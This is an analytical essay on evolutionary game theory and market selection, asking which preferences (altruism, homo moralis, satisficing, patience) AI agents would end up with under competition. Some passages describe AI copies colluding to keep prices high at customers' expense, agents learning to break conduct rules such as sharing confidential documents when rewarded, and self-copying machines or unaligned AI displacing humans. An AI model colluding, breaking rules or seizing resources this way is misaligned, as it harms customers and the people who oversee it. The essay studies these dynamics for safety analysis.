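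Bester and Güth studied types that differ in how much they care about the other player's payoff. The stable type is altruistic if one player's effort encourages the other's, and spiteful if it discourages it. With moderate encouragement (c = 0.5 in their notation), the stable type gives its own payoff a weight of 0.75 and the other player's a weight of 0.25. A self-interested partner who recognizes an altruist contributes more, and the altruist gains more from this than it loses by being generous. Alger and Weibull stress in their survey that the altruists' success therefore doesn't come from meeting other altruists.

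Bullies, who always fight, benefit from visibility in the same way. In a Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 4 and a loss of 6 from injury, self-interested players who meet each other fight with probability 2/3 and earn 0.67 on average. When they recognize a bully, they back down, and the bully takes 4. Abhijit Banerjee and Weibull showed that bullies and self-interested players can coexist in fixed shares. With these payoffs, bullies make up 10/13 of the population, about 77 percent, and both types earn only 0.15 on average. Bullies are norm-followers in a sense, because they keep to a rule even when breaking it would earn them more, but they are not the kind AI safety researchers have in mind.

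### How far the results reach

In the duopoly, a small bias is hard to eliminate because its direct cost is negligible compared with the gain when the rival responds to it. If one of two profit-maximisers acquires a bias of 0.2 and its rival doesn't notice, the biased firm's profit falls from 16 to 15.99, because profit is almost flat near its peak. If the rival notices and cuts back, the biased firm's profit rises to about 16.26.

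Heifetz and colleagues prove that this holds for almost every combination of payoffs and biases in a very broad class. The indirect effect is almost never exactly zero, so a small bias in one direction or the other yields a higher payoff than none, and no process in which types with higher payoffs grow faster can settle on pure self-interest. The theorem requires visible preferences, actions that vary continuously (like output or price) and equilibria that are not at the limits of the possible actions. It does not cover choices between a few fixed options, and it does not determine the bias's direction or size.

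In their 2007 paper *Evolution of Preferences*, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya allowed every possible preference over outcomes and let the chance of seeing an opponent's preferences range from zero to one. When preferences are fully visible, behaviour can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that it gives everyone the highest payoff they could get by all acting alike. Newcomers can undermine any less efficient behaviour through a "secret handshake", in which they treat incumbents just as incumbents treat each other but do better among themselves.

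This seems to contradict the duopoly, where the stable firms each earn 11.52 although they would earn 18 if each made only 3 units. Alger and Weibull's survey attributes the difference to the set of preferences that can arise. Managers in the duopoly differ only in how much they like output, and none of them can produce a lot against other types but little against their own. Even a modest change to the set of possible preferences alters the result. If managers differ instead in how they weigh the rival's profit, Bester and Güth's formula, extended to this market, gives a spiteful type that subtracts a third of the rival's profit from its own. Two such firms each make 4.5 units and earn 13.50. Predicting which AI preferences will spread therefore requires some knowledge of which preferences developers can produce.

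For hidden preferences, the results agree with one another much more closely:

- Ely and Yilankaya, in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (published in 2001), found that the population's overall play must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in which everyone pursues fitness. Agents may want all sorts of things, but taken together they behave as self-interested agents would.
- Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, reached a similar result for self-interested preferences themselves, which are stable in a wide range of environments if the groups that interact are small compared with the population.
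- Dekel and colleagues confirmed for two-player games with a fixed list of options that stable behaviour must be a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game.

All three assume that agents meet at random in a large population.

Real agents usually know something about each other. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its victim gets 0. Everyone defects. Then a few newcomers arrive who cooperate only when they recognise one of their own, which each does independently with probability p. Against incumbents they defect and earn 1, like everyone else. Against each other they earn on average

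3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

which is 1.29 when p is only 0.1. The newcomers do better than the incumbents, however rarely they recognise each other. Dekel and colleagues found that even a very small chance of seeing an opponent's preferences can upset equilibria that are stable when preferences are completely hidden. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, found the same fragility where the players come from separate populations with fixed roles, such as buyers and sellers.

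The quality of the information matters more than how often it arrives. In the calculation above, a newcomer that recognises its own kind is never mistaken. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, found that when signals are almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (one where each player would lose by changing its action alone) is stable, no matter how often the signals come. Mutual defection is such an equilibrium, so occasional reliable information about another agent's preferences can start cooperation where constant but almost uninformative signals cannot.

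### Homo moralis

Hidden preferences favour self-interest only if agents meet at random. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) kept preferences private but let agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance, which is called assortative matching. Their index of assortativity, σ, is the probability that an established agent meets another established agent minus the probability that a newcomer meets an established agent, in the limit as newcomers become very rare. In that limit, σ equals a newcomer's chance of meeting another newcomer. It is 0 under random matching, and 1/2 when siblings interact and the trait is inherited from their parents.

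Write π(x, y) for the payoff of playing x against y. A rare newcomer that plays y in a population that plays x meets its own kind with probability σ, so on average it earns

(1 − σ)π(y, x) + σπ(y, y)

Suppose that the established agents already choose the strategy that maximises this expression. No newcomer can then do better by acting differently, because the incumbents have taken the best option a newcomer could have. Agents with such preferences are a case of what Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis*, whose utility is

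(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

The first term is ordinary self-interest. The second is the payoff the agent would get if everyone acted as it does, a version of Kant's test for a moral rule. The weight κ is the agent's degree of morality, and evolution favours κ = σ. The proof requires that homo moralis with this weight have a single best reply to its own established strategy, and it shows stability only against types that behave differently. If newcomers of every kind can arise, most types that behave differently from this one are unstable, including self-interested agents wherever their behaviour differs.

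In the prisoner's dilemma above, homo moralis facing a cooperator values cooperation at 3 and defection at 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, so it cooperates once κ is at least 1/2. If agents may randomise, as Alger and Weibull allow, it instead always defects up to κ = 1/4, cooperates two-thirds of the time at κ = 1/2, and always cooperates only from κ = 2/3. Weak assortment therefore does not change behaviour in this game, and self-interested agents survive it. In the Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 4 and a cost of 6, by contrast, any positive κ reduces fighting. At κ = 1/2, the probability of playing Hawk falls from 67 to 22 percent, and the average payoff rises from 0.67 to 1.85.

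Homo moralis is moral only towards the other players in the game. In the duopoly, each firm makes 12/(3 + κ) units. Two firms with κ = 1 each choose the output that would be best if both chose it, which is 3 units. Their customers then pay a price of 6, the same as a cartel would charge, instead of the 4 that competing profit-maximisers would charge.

### When agents choose their partners

Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given, but agents often have some say in whom they deal with. Robert Frank argued in 1987 that people who are committed to cooperating can prosper if they can identify one another. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2026) model agents who choose their partners. Agents form pairs and agree how to act, and they may flip a coin to assign roles. An arrangement lasts if both partners want to keep to the agreement and no two agents would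 both gain by leaving their partners for each other.

One of Wang and Wu's games can be pictured as a job with a supporting role, which pays 2, and a leading role, which pays 8. If both partners insist on leading, each gets 3. Self-interested agents always insist, so they earn 3 when paired with each other. Agents that care only about the pair's total avoid this waste, but they don't mind how the total is divided, so a shrewder type can leave them with the supporting role too often. Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preference that avoid both problems.

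One kind of agent, called *morally constrained selfish*, wants the largest payoff for itself among the outcomes that maximize the pair's total. In this game, such agents flip a coin for the leading role and average 5. Any agent that gets a worse deal can leave and pair with another of its kind. The other kind, *parochial efficient*, cares about the pair's total when its partner is of its own type and gains nothing from dealing with anyone else. These agents seek each other out and also average 5. When types are visible, neither kind earns less on average than a competitor, whatever their shares of the population. Self-interest does equally well only in games where self-interested partners could sustain an efficient agreement.

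When types are hidden, only the parochial agents keep this guarantee. A morally constrained agent may stay in a poor match because it worries that another type will accept its proposal of a new partnership and then behave badly. A parochial agent doesn't have this worry because it places no value on its dealings with other types. Restraint towards one's own group is therefore the kind that survives best. The model probably overstates how fully parochial agents would sort themselves in practice, because it assumes that agents lose nothing by searching for a partner and correctly understand what is going on in the population.

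### Specifications, inspections and copies

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) raise the question of which AI preferences evolution might select only in a footnote that refers readers to Dekel and colleagues. They say more about a related process in which people deliberately choose the preferences of AI agents. In their "preference selection game", each person picks the reward function of an AI agent, and the agents then bargain. People have always hired tough negotiators but could seldom design one. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom that destroys some of what the agents are bargaining over.

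The duopoly shows how such a race could go. Suppose two owners who want only profit each choose a β for a visible AI manager. An owner's best choice is 3 if the rival's manager has β = 0, and 2.4 if the rival's manager has β = 2.4. Both owners therefore end up at 2.4, with a profit of 11.52 each. Evolution would have led to the same outcome, but the owners can reach it in a single round of purchasing. Heifetz and colleagues conclude that in almost every game of the kind they study, an owner gains by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from the owner's own. This counts against the hope that customers will keep AI agents mild simply because the customers are mild themselves.

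This argument depends on the other side knowing the delegate's preferences. A developer can publish a specification of how its model should behave, but training may not have achieved that behavior, and the firm that deploys the model can add instructions that outsiders never see. To a supplier, a published promise of honesty may be close to Pardo's uninformative signal. A thorough inspection of a few agents, including their instructions and records of what they did, comes closer to the rare but accurate view that Dekel and colleagues found so powerful. In the chair-buying example, suppliers need that kind of evidence before the agent's honesty can earn it a better price.

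Software agents can inspect each other in ways that people can't. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Moshe Tennenholtz on programs that can read each other's source code. A program with the instruction "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, otherwise defect" can cooperate safely even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. This works less well for language models, because nobody can yet read their goals from their billions of parameters. But two agents could confirm that they run the same model with the same instructions without understanding the model's goals. Verifying that another agent is a copy is much easier than verifying that it is honest, which favours parochial types over types that treat everyone well.

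When nobody can tell the types apart, the outcome may be much worse than a few lost sales. Hadfield and Koh summarise a model by Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some mutant machines put more effort into copying themselves, and buyers can't perfectly distinguish them from the rest. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. The model doesn't include inspection that improves as the damage becomes obvious, so it is best read as a warning about markets where buyers never learn to recognise the machines that serve them badly.

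Copies also matter for homo moralis when matching is assortative, meaning that copies meet each other more often than other agents meet them. This happens when a firm builds a team of agents from one new variant, or when a platform sends agents to others from the same developer. A model's popularity alone does not create assortment. If a model runs 40 percent of the agents in a market where agents meet at random, its copies make up 40 percent of every agent's encounters, whether or not that agent is a copy. If a rare variant has half its dealings with its own copies, σ is about 1/2, which is enough in the prisoner's dilemma to favour agents that cooperate two-thirds of the time. A platform could estimate σ from its logs of which agents dealt with which.

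Cooperation among copies may come at other people's expense. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a seller of AI agents could indirectly offer collusion by selling competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high together. This assortment also doesn't extend to people, just as Hendrycks argued that kin selection wouldn't. If agents can tell humans from copies, this kind of selection can favour a high κ towards copies and a κ of zero towards humans. Selection would favour better treatment of humans only for some other reason, for example because people can see how an agent behaves and decide whether to deal with it again.

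Many jobs people give to AI involve no such dealings. An agent that fixes a bug or sorts a folder of invoices has no rival or partner who might respond to its preferences. In these situations, which Alger and Weibull call decision problems, visibility and assortment make no difference, and whatever produces the highest payoff wins. If the person paying for the work rewards only speed and price, an agent that works slower or charges more to keep a rule gains nothing in return.

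## Market models: can agents that settle for enough survive?

When nobody responds to an agent's preferences, the agent with the highest payoff wins only if the market rewards the highest payoff. A market might instead keep any firm that covers its costs, and a satisficer could last a long time there. Alchian (1950) described this kind of competition in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Firms that make a profit survive, even if it isn't the maximum profit, and firms that make a loss disappear. A firm only has to be better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs.

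Alchian's firms do not need foresight either. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the people on that road are still travelling, and they seem to have chosen wisely. Long survival can also be luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. An AI agent that has kept its customers for years may have been lucky in the same way, if thousands of others started alongside it.

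Three years later, Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that only firms behaving like profit-maximisers last, because they gain the resources to expand while the others lose them. This is now known as the market selection hypothesis. It implies that competition has already removed satisficers, whereas in Alchian's version a satisficer can survive until a better rival pushes the price below the satisficer's costs.

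Sidney Winter objected from 1964 onwards that real firms follow routines. They are satisficers, keeping a routine while its results are satisfactory and searching for a better one only when results fall short. In a 1971 paper, Winter showed that such firms can reach the same outcome as maximisers, provided an "innovating remnant" keeps trying new methods even while it is doing well. The remnant's discoveries lower prices, which makes the other firms' results unsatisfactory, so they start searching too. In Winter's later work with Richard Nelson, firms also reinvest their earnings, so those with the most profitable routines grow fastest.

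### Why profit-maximisers go bankrupt

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached nearly the opposite of Friedman's conclusion by adding uncertainty and bankruptcy. In their model, a firm holds a cash reserve that random earnings raise or lower. The owner withdraws money from the reserve, and the firm fails when the reserve reaches zero. Money that never leaves the firm is no use to its investors, so profit is the expected value of all withdrawals, with later ones discounted at the interest rate.

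Each dollar in the reserve makes bankruptcy less likely, but the first dollars help more than later ones. At some level, another dollar in the reserve is worth the same as a dollar paid out to the owner. A profit-maximiser pays out everything above that level, so its reserve never grows past it. A long enough run of losses can empty a reserve of limited size, and such a run eventually comes. The firm is therefore certain to fail, and its expected lifetime is finite.

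A firm can escape this fate by paying out less. If it withdraws a constant amount w each year, and w is less than its average earnings m, its reserve tends to grow. The probability that it never fails is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

where y is its starting reserve and s the variance of its yearly earnings.

Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Under Dutta and Radner's equations, the maximiser holds up to $5.74 million in reserve and, starting from that limit, lasts 27.5 years on average. A firm that starts with the same reserve but pays out only $0.5 million a year has a 76 percent chance of lasting for ever. At an interest rate of 5 percent, however, the maximiser would hold up to $8.38 million and last 121 years on average, so for a patient firm, failure can be too distant to matter even though it is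 certain.

Survival also costs the owners money. In the 10 percent case, the maximiser's payments are worth $10 million to its owners, and the survivor's only about $4.4 million. That is less than the reserve the survivor started with, so no investor would finance it. Dutta and Radner answer that investors demand only the market rate of return. An entrepreneur with an unusually productive business can pay them that rate and keep the rest of the surplus in the firm as a reserve. If new firms keep arriving and some in each cohort do this, the number of firms that survive for ever grows while profit-maximisers keep failing, and maximisers eventually make up a negligible share of all firms.

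This result concerns the number of firms, and the distribution of wealth among them can look quite different. Dutta and Radner mention a related model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which most firms eventually are ones that aim to survive, while the few remaining profit-maximisers hold most of the wealth. If the worry is about which AI systems control resources, wealth is the better measure.

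The result also fails if competitors can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors then have no reason to finance anyone else. Software comes much closer to meeting this condition than factories do. A developer can start a thousand copies of its best agent in minutes, although it cannot copy a rival's customers, private data or access to computing power as easily. Dutta and Radner's argument therefore gives more reason to expect restrained companies to survive than to expect restrained agents to.

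The survivors limit only what they pay out. When the set of investments is fixed, the policy with the best chance of surviving forever pays out nothing. An AI system that followed this policy would accumulate resources indefinitely, which a bounded goal should prevent.

### When everyone copies the top earner

Maximisers can also lose because their rivals harm them. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, pointed out that a firm with market power may give up some profit and, by doing so, reduce its competitors' profits by more. The firm is then less likely to survive than if it had maximised, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

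In the earlier duopoly, two profit-maximisers make 4 units each and earn 16. If one raises its output to 5, the price falls to 3, and it earns 15 while its rival earns 12. The expanding firm earns less than before, but anyone comparing the two firms would copy it because it earns more than its rival. Once both make 5, either can get ahead again by making 6. The process stops when both make 6 and the price equals the production cost of zero. A firm that then cuts back to 5 raises the price to 1 and earns 5, but its rival earns 6, so nobody copies the cut.

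Vega Redondo (1996) proved in *The evolution of walrasian behavior* that this is the only long-run outcome when firms imitate success and occasionally experiment. A satisficer fares badly under this process. Suppose it makes 4 units and is content with a profit of 12. When its rival expands to 5 units, the satisficer still earns at least 12, so it doesn't change. But a new entrant, or the satisficer's own owner, will look at the results and copy the rival. The satisficer's rule disappears even though it met its own standard, and further imitation pushes every firm's profit below 12.

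Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2008) showed in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that a tiny difference in fixed costs can undo this mathematical result. A firm with slightly lower costs remains the top earner after a small change in output in either direction, and the others copy the change because they do not know that lower costs are why it earns the most. Output can then drift to any level at which all firms produce the same amount. In computer simulations where firms tried a random output 10 or 20 percent of the time, the cost advantage raised profits by more than 35 percent.

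People did not behave as the simulations predicted. Apesteguia and colleagues put 45 students into groups of three. In each of 60 rounds, the students chose how much to produce, then saw each other's choices and earnings. Their joint profit would have been highest at 20 units each. The Nash equilibrium was 30 units each, and the price fell to zero at 40. In seven groups all firms were alike, and in the other eight, one firm received a bonus every round. Average output per firm was 34.1 units without the bonus and 34.7 with it. In both kinds of group, 40 was the most common choice and profits were about 40 percent below the Nash level. The students may have been imitating each other or trying to beat each other, and the results don't show which.

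Seeing rivals' results seems to be the important condition. In two earlier experiments that Apesteguia and colleagues cite, people settled at the Nash equilibrium when they had only the information needed for a best reply, and competed harder once they could see their rivals' results. Public leaderboards give AI developers similar information. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the imitation result to other games, including the use of a common resource. For example, an agent that overuses a shared database slows itself down, but it may slow moderate users more and so outperform them.

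The effect is strongest where a few sellers compete. With thousands of sellers, each one hardly affects the price, so the profit-maximising output is already close to the competitive one. Customers gain from low prices, so selection on relative profit is not always bad for people. It becomes dangerous when agents can get ahead by harming others in ways the customer does not notice or does not mind.

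### Satisficers that learn to cooperate

Satisficers do much better in models where each agent compares its results with an aspiration and nobody copies the most successful agent. Suppose two satisficers repeatedly play the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), and each wants at least 2. An agent that gets this repeats its action, and one that gets less may switch. Mutual defection leaves both below 2, so either may switch. When only one defects, the cooperator gets 0 and eventually defects too. Mutual cooperation gives both 3, so once they reach it, they stay.

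This depends on the aspiration. An agent that wants only 1 is content with mutual defection, while one that wants 4 will not settle for cooperation. In a 1998 model, Rajeeva Karandikar, Dilip Mookherjee, Debraj Ray and Fernando Vega-Redondo therefore let each player's aspiration drift towards the payoffs it has been getting, with an occasional small random shock. If the drift is slow enough and shocks are rare, the players cooperate most of the time. A pair stuck in mutual defection comes to expect only 1, but a small upward shock to one player's aspiration can make it dissatisfied and start a search that ends in cooperation. A pair that stops cooperating still expects about 3 for a while, so it keeps searching until it cooperates again.

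Jonathan Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray studied a wider range of games and found more possible outcomes. In their model, play can settle on an outcome that is efficient and gives each player more than it could guarantee itself, or on a Nash equilibrium in which neither player would be hurt if the other changed its action. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection qualify, so whether satisficing players end up cooperating depends on the aspirations they start with.

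The same mechanism produces collusion between competing sellers. In Huw Dixon's 2000 model, many duopolies share one economy, and every firm aspires to the average profit of all firms. In the duopoly above, two firms that make 3 units each earn 18, the highest average profit a pair can reach. Their profit therefore never falls below the economy's average, and they never change their output. As more pairs find this arrangement, the average rises, and the remaining firms become dissatisfied and experiment. The economy moves towards full collusion and the cartel price of 6 without any firm intending it.

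The effect of a maximiser entering depends on how long agents deal with each other. Suppose satisficers in the prisoner's dilemma have learned to cooperate and aspire to a payoff of 3 a round. One of them meets an agent that always defects. It gets 0 for cooperating, so it switches to defection. That earns it 1, which is still below its aspiration, so it switches back. If its aspiration takes ten rounds to fall to 1, the satisficer earns 5 in that time and the defector earns 30. After that, both defect and earn 1 a round.

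| Pairing | Earnings over 10 rounds | Earnings over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two satisficers | 30 each | 300 each |
| Satisficer and defector | 5 and 30 | 95 and 120 |
| Two defectors | 10 each | 100 each |

If agents meet at random and deal with each other for ten rounds, defectors always do better on average. Over 100 rounds, satisficers do better once they make up about 3 percent of the population, because a defector's early gains are small compared with what it loses later. A maximiser that looks far enough ahead would therefore cooperate with satisficers.

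Where actions can vary smoothly, a far-sighted maximiser can do better by taking as much as the satisficer will tolerate. Suppose a satisficer in the duopoly makes 3 units and is content with a profit of 13.5. The maximiser's best choice is then to make 4.5 units, which earns it 20.25 and leaves the satisficer with exactly 13.5, so the satisficer does not change its output. If the satisficer aspires to 16, a maximiser that avoids provoking it makes about 3.67 units and earns 19.56. The satisficer then earns as much as each of two maximisers would, but still less than its rival. This arrangement can last if every agent that earns enough stays in the market, but it breaks down if owners or developers copy the top earner.

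### Copies that share the same risk

So far, each agent has succeeded or failed independently. But AI agents often come in many copies, which may all make the same mistake at once. In 2011, Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published a model of how selection acts on such populations. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies that model to an agent that must sometimes choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct, for example when a user urgently wants a confidential document.

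In each generation, every copy in a lineage faces the same situation. In 80 percent of generations the environment rewards the copies that complete the task, and in the other 20 percent it rewards those that keep to the rule. Each rewarded copy produces m new copies, and the others produce none. If a share f of the lineage completes the task, the lineage is multiplied by mf in the first kind of generation and by m(1 − f) in the second. Because these factors multiply over time, long-run growth depends on their average logarithm,

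log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

where p is the frequency with which the environment rewards the task, here 0.8. The slope of this expression is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero when f = p. The lineage grows fastest when 80 percent of its copies complete the task and 20 percent keep to the rule.

| Share completing the task | Chance that one copy is rewarded | Long-run growth per generation if m = 3 |
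|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | Dies out the first time the rule is rewarded |
| 95% | 77% | × 1.58 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.82 |
| 50% | 50% | × 1.50 |

A single copy does best by always completing the task. But a lineage in which every copy does so lasts five generations on average and has about a 1 percent chance of surviving twenty. Its average size across all possible histories is the largest, growing by a factor of 2.4 per generation, but this average comes from a few lucky histories that become rarer over time. An agent that maximises its own expected success can therefore belong to a lineage that is almost certain to disappear.

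Brennan and colleagues compare three ways of making this choice. The first is to complete the task every time. This policy grows fastest in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only task completion. When conduct also counts, it lasts an average of only 1.6 generations in their main numerical example, which has 144 situations with different stakes.

The second policy gives the task and the rule fixed weights and is more likely to choose whichever has the higher weighted value. It never dies out, because some copies always take each action. But if the task has any weight, a valuable enough task makes the agent break the rule almost every time, even where people never reward this. For example, an agent that usually protects a confidential document will share it if the request is urgent enough. In the numerical example, even with the best weights, the lineage's log growth per generation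 is 0.074 lower than under the ideal policy. After 100 generations, it is less than a thousandth of the ideal lineage's size.

The third policy learns how often completing the task has been rewarded in each situation, and completes it about that often. After 20,000 generations its loss was 0.005, roughly a fifteenth of the loss from fixed weights. Selection here favours whatever mixture of behaviour the environment rewards, good or bad. The policy comes to break the rule less and less where the environment never rewards breaking it, but learns to break it sometimes where that is sometimes rewarded.

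Learned restraint also wears off. Suppose an agent has met a situation 100 times, and following the rule worked out better every time. If it then moves to a sandbox that rewards only the task, most of its copies will break the rule after about 100 contrary experiences. But if someone checks one copy after each experience, they will more likely than not have seen a violation after only 12. With 1,000 earlier experiences, the figures rise to 1,000 and 37, so more experience delays the first violation much less than it delays widespread violations. If an agent instead moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, most of its copies will break the rule after at most seven contrary experiences, however long its earlier training.

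An absolute rule does not weaken over time. It has no disadvantage where people never reward breaking it, and if a single violation would shut down every copy, only an absolute rule makes survival certain. An agent that has to learn the rule, starting with no leaning either way, has less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 139 such situations without a violation. But the designer may be wrong about what people want. If people want the rule broken 5 percent of the time, and an agent that refuses then leaves no copies, a lineage with the absolute rule lasts 20 encounters on average.

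Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the 144-situation environment. A network that learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and kept training on its whole history, came close to the ideal mixture. Networks trained by reinforcement learning to repeat their own rewarded actions moved towards always choosing the action more likely to be rewarded, which is best for one copy but ruinous for the lineage. These networks are far simpler than language models, and the setup gives agents no way to deceive the evaluator or ask for clarification.

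### Which limits cost growth

These models can be used to work out how a limit on effort, quantity, risk or conduct affects growth. Effort is the simplest case. Suppose the chair-buying agent can get quotes spread evenly between $80 and $100, and each quote costs the equivalent of $0.40 a chair. An agent that accepts the first quote of $90 or less needs two quotes on average and spends an average of $85.80 a chair, including the cost of the quotes. The best rule is to accept the first quote of $84 or less, which takes five quotes on average and lowers the total to $84.00. An agent that holds out for $81 or less needs twenty quotes on average and spends $88.50. Even a maximiser does best by stopping at a set price, so a satisficer with a well-chosen aspiration does just as well.

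But if searching becomes cheap, with each quote costing only $0.004 a chair, the best cut-off and the total cost both fall to $80.40, while an agent that still accepts any quote up to $90 pays about $85.01. Its disadvantage grows from $1.80 to $4.61 a chair. Cheaper computing therefore increases the disadvantage of a fixed aspiration and makes Winter's innovating remnant more dangerous to satisfied firms. An aspiration that rises with what others achieve would close much of the gap, but the agent would then behave more like a maximiser.

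A limit on quantity can hold back a lineage less than it holds back a single agent. An agent that stops after one order will never have the largest turnover, but a firm with ten orders can start ten such agents, so the lineage keeps growing although each copy stops. The firm loses the business that an open-ended agent would have found without being asked. The limit does more harm where firms compete on rank, as in the duopoly, because holding back output leaves room for a rival to expand.

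Limits on risk protect growth when copies succeed or fail together. If every maximising agent orders from the cheapest supplier and that supplier goes bankrupt, all the orders fail at once. Satisficers that accept the first good offer will probably spread their orders over several suppliers, but they would hit the best proportions only by luck. When copies' outcomes are independent, limits on risk don't protect growth. In the 80 percent example, the best share of copies completing the task rises to 88 percent if copies share the same outcome only half the time, to 97 percent if they share it a tenth of the time, and to 100 percent if they never share it.

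Whether agents that follow rules of conduct survive depends largely on what happens to them after they refuse a task or break a rule. The 80 percent example assumes that every copy that makes the wrong choice disappears, but Brennan and colleagues also work out what happens when some remain. If wrongly refusing leaves half the copies and wrongly breaking the rule leaves none, a lineage grows fastest by always refusing, as long as people want the task done no more than half the time. If wrongly refusing leaves no copies and wrongly breaking the rule leaves at least 20 percent of them, a lineage in the 80 percent environment grows fastest by always breaking the rule.

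## Long-run growth: does competition select goals or only saving?

The firms that last in Dutta and Radner's model pay out less than they earn, and what their owners want to do with the money makes no difference. The same may hold for AI. Suppose one system wants to fund hospitals and another wants to make paperclips. Both can put off spending, invest everything they earn and guard their property equally well. Their accounts will look the same until one starts to spend. Competition would then be nearly neutral among final goals (the things an agent wants for their own sake) and would select only for patience.

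### Stealing the rival's strategy

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning resources that they can later use for any purpose. The name comes from board games. If an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy. Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments and did not claim that it always holds.

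Space settlement is the most extreme test of the idea. Suppose two civilisations set out at the same time to settle distant galaxies. One wants to fill them with happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. The first has to give its probes an extra instruction, which is to build happy societies once there is nowhere left to go. A probe that can cross intergalactic space and build copies of itself already carries so much data that the extra instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Luck with routes and collisions would matter far more, and each civilisation would end up with about half the galaxies.

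Christiano's post also lists ways the assumption can fail:

- Some goals are easier to check than others, which makes it easier to train AI systems and build institutions to pursue them. Profit is easier to measure than well-being.
- Groups can coordinate more easily around simple goals.
- Some values depend on living people to decide what the resources are eventually for, and people are easy to kill or manipulate.
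- Some values are easier to argue for.
- An agent that cares less about destruction can gain more from threats.
- People also care about the present, so they spend part of what they have now.

A threat can decide a contest between agents with equal resources. Suppose a cautious agent and a reckless one each have an even chance of ending up in control if neither attacks. An attack wins outright with probability 0.6 and otherwise destroys everything. The reckless agent cares only about winning, so it will attack if it gets the chance. The cautious agent moves first, and values its own victory at 1, its rival's at 0.7 and destruction at 0. Attacking is worth 0.6 to it, and surrendering is worth 0.7. If it waits, its rival will attack, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. It therefore surrenders, even though it could have copied any of its rival's moves.

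Christiano thought caring about the present would give unaligned systems a one-time advantage but wouldn't change the basic dynamics. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value. It also matters whether the advantage occurs only once.

### What markets select

Economists have studied a similar question about traders. Lawrence Blume and David Easley (1992) and Alvaro Sandroni (2000) asked which traders end up with the wealth when they differ in their beliefs and preferences. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley proved that in complete markets, survival depends only on a trader's beliefs and its discount factor, the weight it gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. Markets are complete when, for any event that might occur, traders can buy a claim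 that pays out if it does.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two in a survival index for markets where each period's events are independent of the last:

index = log β − I

Here β is the discount factor, and I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. If the true probability of event s is ρ(s) and the trader believes it is r(s), then I is the sum over all events of ρ(s) × log(ρ(s)/r(s)). I is zero when the beliefs are accurate. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, which means its consumption tends to zero.

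In the simplest case, traders consume a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each period, invest the rest, and divide their investment among events according to how likely they think each one is. A trader that believes a fair coin lands heads 60 percent of the time has an I of about 0.020, which slows its growth in wealth as much as investing 2 percent less each period. If it has a β of 0.99, it will still drive out a trader with accurate beliefs and a β of 0.96, because its higher saving more than makes up for its inaccurate beliefs.

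Attitude to risk does not appear in the index, which is encouraging for cautious AI agents, but the proof has conditions. It assumes that traders always want more, which excludes satisficers, and that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. Blume and Easley warn that the result may fail if resources grow too quickly. They also found that attitudes to risk can matter for survival in incomplete markets. One reason is that agents that can't insure against a bad year may save more as a precaution, and how much more depends on their attitude to risk. AI developers operate in incomplete markets because they can't buy complete insurance against a regulator's ban or a rival's breakthrough.

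### One-off and continuing costs

Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and earn the same return. Each year the first spends 1 percent of its wealth, the second spends 2 percent, and both reinvest the rest. The ratio of the second agent's wealth to the first's is then multiplied by 0.98/0.99 every year, whatever the return.

| What the second agent does | Its share of their joint wealth after 10 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
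|---|---|---|---|
| Gives away a fifth of its wealth at the start, then reinvests 99% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Reinvests 98.9% every year | 50% | 47% | 38% |
| Reinvests 98% every year | 47% | 27% | 0.6% |

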